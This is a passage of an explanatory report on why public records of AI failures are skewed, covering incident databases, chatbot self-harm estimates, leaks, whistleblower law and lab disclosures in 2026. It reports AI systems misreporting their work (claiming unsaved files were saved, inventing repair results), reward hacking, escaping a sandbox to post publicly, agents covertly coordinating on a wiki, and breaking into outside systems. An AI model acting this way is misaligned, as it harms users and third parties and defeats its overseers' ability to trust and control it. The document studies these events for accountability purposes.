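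In late February 2026, when the OECD site carried the same remark about the falling share, the monitor had about 13,664 entries. By early December it had about 19,533, a rise of 43 percent in nine months. Because so many of the entries are duplicates or warnings, the rise is a poor measure of how often AI caused harm.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the failure rate from the amount of use for one kind of harm. They considered conversations in which American users sought a chatbot's help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. These are their figures, with the individual cases counted separately:

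| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Entries about individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By these estimates, harm per conversation fell by about 44 percent, although the total number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds because so many more people were using chatbots. Someone who looked only at the database might conclude that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

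Half of the 12 entries for 2025 were about individual cases. Of the rest, three described safety tests and three were general reports, including a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed the duplicates and general reports.

The formula from the previous section, exposure × failure rate × inclusion probability, explains the sixfold rise. Exposure tripled and the failure rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, so the number of entries per harmful conversation must have risen to about 3.6 times its earlier level. The 3.6 figure is rough because it depends on very small counts. The database also records mainly deaths and injuries, which follow only a tiny share of bad replies.

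The estimates rest on several assumptions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to every major chatbot and every month of 2024 and 2025. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed, based on OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations, that the harmful share was 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

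The exposure and the number of harmful conversations are both calculated from the same 0.15 percent, so it cancels out when one divides harmful conversations by exposure. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's grades for its own models. If OpenAI graded them too leniently, or if rival chatbots improved less, the true fall was smaller. OpenAI's share of users was shrinking over the period, which makes its figures less representative of the whole market.

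An average can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the well-known suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involved teenagers, and teenagers like services such as Character.AI, whose characters tend to agree with users. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers and these services separately.

Mengesha and colleagues call their confidence in the result "medium". They assumed that the true number of harmful conversations was probably between half and twice their estimate, and that their estimate of exposure could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. They then ran many simulations with values from these ranges. The trend was "mitigating" in 58.6 percent of the simulations, meaning that exposure rose while harm per conversation did not. It was "escalating" in 9.8 percent, with harm per conversation rising too, and too flat to classify in 31.6 percent.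 The improvement is therefore more likely than not but far from certain, and the percentages depend on rough estimates of the error ranges.

Comparing whole years also hides a turning point, a risk Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge in their method. On their assumptions, about 31,000 Americans a week had a harmful conversation in January 2024. That figure rose with the number of users until July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 a week by December as OpenAI's newer models replaced the old ones. Even if that improvement was real, a chatbot that mishandled 60 percent of its conversations with suicidal people for a year and a half is hard to call adequate. The growing list of deaths made the trend look worse than it probably was, but it drew attention to a serious failure that was far more common than the list showed.

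### Failures that make poor stories

Other failures seldom become news. Suppose an AI coding assistant tells a programmer that it has saved some files when it hasn't, and the programmer loses an afternoon's work. Nobody is hurt, the explanation is technical, and the programmer may assume it was an ordinary bug. If it happened at a company, confidentiality rules may stop the programmer from telling outsiders. The event could be lost at attribution, disclosure or capture, even though people who fear losing control of AI want to know when an AI misleads its users.

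Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for such cases outside the news. They searched the social network X for posts in which users shared screenshots of AI systems misbehaving, or links to the conversations. They were looking for "scheming", where an AI secretly pursues goals its users or makers don't want, and related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026, and a cheap AI model narrowed these to 183,420 that might be relevant. A stronger model then scored these from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

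Many of the incidents involved deception. Claude Opus 4.6 twice told a user it had saved files to disk when it had not, and the data was lost. For months, Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Another agent invented results to make a software repair look successful, and said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry".

The AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the 698. The cases it did include usually had an obvious victim or a large loss. In one, an agent published an article attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In two others, an agent wiped a user's entire drive and another deleted a company's database. Atherton counted seven failures of agents and similar tools among the 109 new entries from February to April 2026, while Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 319 incidents on X in a single month of that period. The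 two counts use different definitions, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

News-based lists can therefore make the labs look better than they are in the area that worries their critics most. The X study is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' point that dangerous behaviour is rare. It found no catastrophic cases, and its 698 incidents are very few compared with the number of conversations people have with AI. But a lack of news coverage is poor evidence that milder deception is rare.

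The X sample has its own biases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for words that suggest scheming or alarm, so they collected failures and not ordinary conversations. People who post about AI on X are more likely than most to be programmers or enthusiasts, so a lab whose coding tools are popular with them will probably have more entries. Screenshots can be fake. An AI that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the most harmful incidents might come from incompetence rather than scheming. The evidence for most of the 698 incidents was only moderately strong, with 516 scoring exactly 5 and 30 scoring 7 or more.

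The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 at the start of the study to 319 at the end. Posts that might describe scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion can't easily explain the whole rise. But several companies released more capable agents during those months, and more people may have been using them or posting better evidence. Without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, nobody can tell whether they became more likely to misbehave on each one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think such behaviour is almost certainly more common than their data show, but measuring the difference would require the labs' own monitoring records.

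## Leaks, whistleblowers and company disclosures

A user can post a screenshot of a chatbot that lied, but many failures happen during training and testing, where only the lab's staff can see them. Outsiders learn of these if an employee talks, somebody sues, a researcher finds traces online, a victim complains or the lab publishes an account. Each route reveals some kinds of failure more often than others.

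### Employees who leak and employees who leave

Employees who contact reporters risk losing their jobs, so most have a strong reason, often that they lost an argument at work. Leaks therefore over-represent disputes. If everyone at a lab agrees that a test went wrong and someone quickly fixes the problem, nobody has a grievance to take to the press. Leaks also over-represent the most famous labs, because more reporters have contacts there. They can also come late. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

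People who resign can speak more freely, but they are not typical of the staff. Someone who thinks a lab neglects safety is more likely than a contented colleague to leave and to explain the decision in public. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This judgement about priorities doesn't add to a count of failures, but Leike had watched decisions that outsiders never see.

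Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and those who refused to sign stood to lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

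These terms made the labs look better than they were by silencing the people most likely to have criticisms. They also distort trends. If former OpenAI employees criticised the company more after May 2024 than before, part of the increase may only show that they were now allowed to.

Money and fear still discourage employees from speaking out. Staff at a private company usually need its permission to sell their shares, and few other employers offer AI researchers comparable computers and pay. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

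### What whistleblower law covers

The letter's signatories argued that much of what worries them about AI is legal, so ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report crimes, don't cover it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes that gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. The largest developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

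SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow in three respects. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on older laws. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The employee must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone suitable inside the company, so the law does not protect one who goes to a newspaper.

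The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's AI law, opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. These reports also go to officials, so better protection can increase the number of failures that regulators hear about without adding any to the public list.

### What comes out in court

A lawsuit can force a lab to hand over documents and make its leaders testify under oath, so it may produce better evidence than an anonymous leak. But somebody must have a legal claim and the money or motive to pursue it. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, they made public his conversations with ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who owns OpenAI's direct competitor xAI, also sued the company. His suit brought out evidence including testimony by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever about a 52-page memo criticising Sam Altman's conduct.

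A failure that hurt nobody, or hurt many people slightly, rarely leads to a court case, so court records over-represent harm to identifiable people and disputes among the rich. Settlements and confidentiality orders keep other material private. More may emerge from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fifteen American states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026).

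### The wiki incident

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) wrote roughly 17,000 posts there. They used the site as a message board to swap answers to tasks OpenAI had set them.

At least two groups of people noticed the posts at the time. A moderator of the wiki began deleting them in June. Somebody on OpenAI's network was reading the site from 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The public heard nothing until 4 September, when Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) alongside a report by outside researchers. The researchers, including Sydney Von Arx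 of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents.

The story also relied on insiders. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that attempts to investigate such activity more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. The visits of 21 June, 75 days before publication, show that someone at OpenAI was looking at the wiki, but not that its leaders understood what had happened. OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it found out, as Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*.

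The researchers were also lucky that the wiki kept a public history of its edits, and that about half the names the agents used suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". If the agents had used a private server and ordinary names, the researchers might have found nothing, or found the posts without knowing whose they were. Outside researchers over-sample failures that leave traces on the open web and can be linked to a particular lab.

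OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki earlier. It published a full technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August and replied to a letter from members of Congress on 31 August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, notes that neither document mentioned the wiki, and calls the second omission a cover-up. OpenAI's defence is that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on it. That is a fair explanation for the report but not for the reply, because Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked whether OpenAI knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

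METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to study the Hugging Face breach. Even outside investigators with good access can miss a failure just outside their remit, and the period they examined began on 26 June, four days after the wiki posts stopped.

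### A research matter?

On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged the incident and explained its silence. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote, meaning that when models acted against their makers' intentions, it described this in research publications such as system cards, which labs publish alongside new models. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, with the usual investigation and prompt public notice, but had seen the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already written about.

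The Next Web considers the distinction real because only the Hugging Face breach had security consequences for another company. But this is a weak reason for saying nothing about the wiki posts, since the wiki also belonged to someone else and its moderator was trying to remove them. A lab that reports misbehaviour in system cards can also wait until its next release, when the information may be less useful to others.

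Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that labs must be required to disclose such events. The argument for this is that a voluntary system leaves the decision to the party with the most to lose. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered these events. OpenAI did send a report to the European Commission, which does not publish such reports and would not say when this one arrived. The wiki case did not clearly fit any category of event that OpenAI had agreed to report by a deadline. A mandatory rule would therefore have to define misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm but is still a warning sign.

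Von Arx went further and doubted that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki posts. Publicity might have made the company take more precautions. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of its teams had seen related misbehaviour in late May, and that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Part of the problem was that OpenAI communicated poorly about failures internally, and a lab cannot disclose failures if the responsible people don't know about them.

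Within hours of the Reuters story, other people found more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases seen on the wiki. A group of volunteers soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were small, and many were not independently confirmed. The volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

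So many finds in such a short time suggest that nobody had looked properly before and that more remain. But the volunteers were searching for the habits of agents they already attributed to OpenAI, so they were likely to find more of that lab's failures and miss other labs' agents, which may write differently. OpenAI's tally is growing partly because the search started with its agents.

### From one case to nineteen

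On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six new cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving third parties, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

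OpenAI's disclosure procedure should bring out failures that involve no dispute, victim or outside witness, which the other routes mostly miss. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". But Forlini (2026) observes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the procedure is voluntary, so the company can still keep a case to itself. The slowest track also applies to the failures that outsiders have the strongest reason to hear about, because those failures may affect them.

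By 16 October OpenAI's page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four cases OpenAI added that week all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. The most recent case, from 6 October, was on the page within ten days.

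The 19 cases are concentrated in early summer. OpenAI's models may have behaved worse then and improved later, because the company has since tightened its security and stopped models from using the live internet during training and testing. But OpenAI was also searching its old records with the Hugging Face breach in mind, so it naturally found cases from around that time. Almost none of the cases were published before September, and the surge that followed mostly reflects the new procedure.

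The page also gives no failure rate, because OpenAI chose the cases and does not say how many runs it searched to find each one. Companies rarely publish the total number of runs they checked, but OpenAI gave an approximate figure in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK, the company said it had reviewed tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months. It found about 1,000 that set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and none that set off alerts at the highest severity level.

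### Victims who find out, and victims who must be told

A failure that damages someone else's property gives the owner a reason to speak publicly. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that intruders had been in its systems. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI led the company to its own agents. It connected them with the break-in the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. That was quick, only five days after Hugging Face's announcement, but the breach was already public. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI would have controlled the timing.

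On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not notice. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff read the email the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government later gave to parliament.

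Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". Up to 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, which suggests poor detection. OpenAI then chose to wait at least 29 more days. It said it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

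OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records. Critics can fairly fault the company's security and promptness. But Australians know about the breach because OpenAI searched its old records and told them, and a lab that never ran such a search would not have found a similar breach to report.

### Does openness make a lab look worse?

The summer of 2026 came close to testing the hypothetical comparison between a lab that publishes 80 percent of its mistakes and one that lets out 10 percent. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also broken into another company during a test.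 Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes Google as one of the only labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

On 10 September, a reader judging these three labs by known break-ins would have ranked Google best with none, Meta second with one and Anthropic worst with four. About a week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini models had got into three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed it. An outside security firm, Irregular, had been testing the models, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the episode mainly to human error in setting up the test. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months".

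Google's record had looked clean because the company hadn't disclosed its incidents. Its models did not become more dangerous in the week its count rose from zero to three. The new figures make the earlier ranking worthless, but they don't establish that Google and Anthropic are equally careful, because nobody outside the labs knows how many such tests each one ran or whether they counted incidents in the same way.

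| Episode | When it happened | When the public learned of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | May and June 2026 | 4 September | Outside researchers, insiders and Reuters |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | June 2026 | Late September | OpenAI told the Australian agency on 10 September |
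| Google's Gemini in three companies | May 2026 | Mid-September | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it |
| Four incidents with Anthropic's Claude | During security tests | 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic |

OpenAI's openness explains only part of its bad summer. Outsiders exposed the wiki posts, and the company had left at least one direct question about similar cases unanswered. The Hugging Face breach counts against OpenAI even without a comparison to other labs, because the company called it the most severe activity of its kind by its models to date. But the number of published cases, 19, can count against OpenAI in a comparison only if the other labs have searched their own records as thoroughly and published what they found.

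The late confirmations from Meta and Google strengthen the critics' wider argument. By late September four leading labs had acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so a defender could no longer say, as one could have in July, that OpenAI had an unusual problem. Google acknowledged it only after a newspaper had the story. A lab's silence is therefore poor evidence of safety, as the compiler of AI Lab Watch had warned about xAI.

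### What companies tell investors

American law requires regular public disclosures from companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. These companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how much these filings reveal about AI. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had made or used the AI involved. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the event.

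The companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 percent) in their filings. For half of the incidents, the filings did not mention even the general type of risk, before or after. Coverage depended heavily on who was harmed. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. After an incident, most companies left the relevant passage unchanged or made only vague changes to it. Meta added AI agents to its list of possible risks without acknowledging that such an incident had already happened.

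The figures do not show that companies hide 98 percent of their failures. A company may announce an incident on its website but leave it out of its filings, and a misleading picture in Google's search results is too minor to interest shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The figures also do not describe AI labs in general. The sample includes carmakers and retailers but leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not registered with the SEC. Only Alphabet has more recorded incidents than OpenAI.

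In another respect, the 1.7 percent may be too generous to the companies. All 1,901 incidents were already public, and including failures that neither the press nor the company ever mentioned would lower the companies' share of the reporting.

The filings also vary between companies in ways that make them a misleading basis for ranking firms. Tesla had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, which were mostly accidents involving driver assistance, while Amazon had done so before 8 of its 150. Allmendinger and colleagues find that warnings have become more common. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But investors learn very little about how often AI agents make mistakes from a warning that they might. Companies that changed their products after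 an incident, as Cruise did when it recalled the software of all 950 of its driverless cars in 2023, were responding to regulators, courts or the press.

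## Prevented failures and near misses

Nobody can leak, sue over or disclose a failure that never happened. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event" in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), which took its examples from air traffic control and NASA. It is dynamic because people constantly make small corrections to keep a system steady, and a non-event because the result is that nothing happens. If an air traffic controller sends one aircraft higher ten minutes before it would have met another, there is no collision for reporters to write about.

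Insiders also have trouble seeing the failures they prevented. Weick observed that people rarely know how many mistakes they could have made but didn't, so they have only a crude idea of how reliable they are. After a long period without accidents, they may decide that their precautions are unnecessary. According to *High-Reliability Health Care*, staff at organisations with very few serious accidents are not reassured by years without one, and they report small problems while these are still easy to fix.

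Prevention is easiest to see when somebody else fails to prevent the same thing. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, and she became famous for it because the drug had injured thousands of babies in other countries.

### The year-2000 repairs

Many computers in the 1990s stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong when the date arrived, but that alone doesn't show whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small all along.

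The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent far less than the United States or Australia and had hardly any more trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that the low spenders often relied less on computers. These countries also benefited from work done elsewhere, since the big software companies sent corrected programs to customers everywhere.

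Better evidence comes from the faults themselves. Programmers could set the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired system and watch what it did. A few errors also escaped repair, including a date fault that made a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculate the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Such faults could clearly do serious harm, though that doesn't mean every repair was worth the money.

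AI models practise on automatically scored tasks, called training environments, and sometimes learn to cheat the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026. During the freeze, it flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty and put those back into use only after fixing them.

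To see what such precautions might have prevented, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that invited cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also gave advice on building bioweapons in order to get a high score from an automatic grader. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same cybersecurity simulations.

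This is better evidence of prevention than a clean record would be, because it includes a comparison. But it probably exaggerates what the freeze achieved, because the experimental model trained on a higher concentration of bad environments than the ordinary mix, which was mostly sound. Anthropic also designed and graded the experiment itself, and its precautions did not prevent the break-ins it disclosed that summer.

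### When a lab visibly holds back

When a lab shows restraint by delaying a release or stopping a training run, there is an event to report. Several such cases became public in 2026, and each could reflect care, a problem caught late, or a wish for good publicity.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and restricted it to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the danger was at least partly real. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, but the systems it attacked in those tests had almost no defences. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, called the announcement "a PR success,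 if nothing else". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, a model that looks harmless today.

The restriction lasted about nine weeks. By late May Anthropic was promising a wide release of equally capable models, citing "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). In June it launched Claude Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as identical to the new restricted model except for limits on what users can do. Anthropic had identified the danger before the release and used the delay to build protections, as a careful lab would. But it also got weeks of headlines about its product's power, so the episode can't show whether the company would hold back if doing so made it look weak.

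OpenAI's first pause of the summer came only after a model had misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. The model was built to work alone for long periods, and OpenAI had already given it to some of its staff. In one example from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), researchers told the model to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) and posted them on the public website GitHub instead. OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

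Publicity is a weak explanation for that pause. Mowshowitz says OpenAI kept the report off its official account because the company worried people would see the report as self-promotion. If labs expect readers to dismiss accounts of prevention as hype, they have a reason to publish fewer of them.

In August OpenAI revealed larger pauses. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the accompanying monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. That addition is substantial, so the pauses had practical effects. But they came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI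 training for two weeks*, points out that the company's own safety policy had also committed it to pausing once a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI thought that Astra, its next flagship, might have reached that level.

The researcher Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks self-interest explains the pauses, because no company wants to train models that hack their own containers and expose the company to lawsuits. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI some credit anyway, but thinks it had previously taken less care than even a selfish company should. For both reasons, the pauses are poor evidence of how OpenAI would act if caution were against its interests. Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced it was slowing the release.

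The best evidence of care is probably OpenAI's decision to shelve a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This time OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. The company also gave up a product that was expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the company doesn't seem to have planned the decision as an advertisement.

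OpenAI's testing worked in this case, but its training had produced a deceptive model, so a critic could count the same event as a failure. The OECD's incident monitor similarly listed OpenAI's August slowdown under the title *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks*, so an act of restraint added one to the count of incidents and hazards.

### Which restraint the public hears about

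Labs mostly decide for themselves which of these stories to tell, and when. OpenAI gave the news of Astra's slowdown first to Axios, which published it as *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's 31 August post described a much less conspicuous decision from February, when the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking.

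The timing of disclosures can mislead anyone who compares labs. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI announced pauses four days later, and Axios ran the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July. A reader on 18 August would have credited only OpenAI with a pause, though Anthropic's was probably already under way.

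Outsiders cannot always recognise restraint. Anthropic's risk report revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A company may withhold a model because it is dangerous, expensive to run or unfinished. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the report moderately reassuring, but only assuming that Anthropic had not left out the worst.

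The public record therefore omits a great deal of ordinary care, which makes the labs look worse than they are, but it also omits the occasions when managers refused safety staff's requests for a delay, which makes them look better. We can't calculate how often a lab holds back when it should without knowing how often somebody had good reason to ask for a delay. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026, so they had a financial reason to appear responsible. Nolan (2026) interviewed Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Adler welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

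### Learning from what nearly happened

A near miss leaves more evidence than a failure that someone prevented early. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, suggests treating each event as one draw from the range of outcomes that the same conditions could have produced. Two aircraft that pass within a hundred metres of each other could easily have collided, so an airline can study the event almost as if they had. Aviation's near-miss reports are based on this reasoning, because airlines can't wait for dozens of crashes before they learn how to avoid them.

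A near miss supports two opposite lessons. A pilot who swerves in time shows both that collisions are a real threat and that pilots can avoid them. March and colleagues called the alarming interpretation "the reality of danger in the guise of safety" and saw no general rule for choosing between it and the comforting one.

People tend to treat near misses as successes. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission went well; in another, the flaw caused trouble but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the spacecraft; in a third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower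 after the failure, though the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think an accident had become less likely. In a real example, pieces of foam regularly struck NASA's space shuttles during launch without causing a disaster, until one fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

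In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. A lab that tells its staff "our models got out, but nobody was hurt" may therefore encourage them to take more risks, even if the statement is true.

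Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had found a more general version of this mistake in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation with a known risk of death. Participants thought the surgeon had reasoned better if the patient lived than if the patient died, although the surgeon had the same information in both versions. Outcomes can be useful evidence when an observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, but these participants had the same information as the surgeon.

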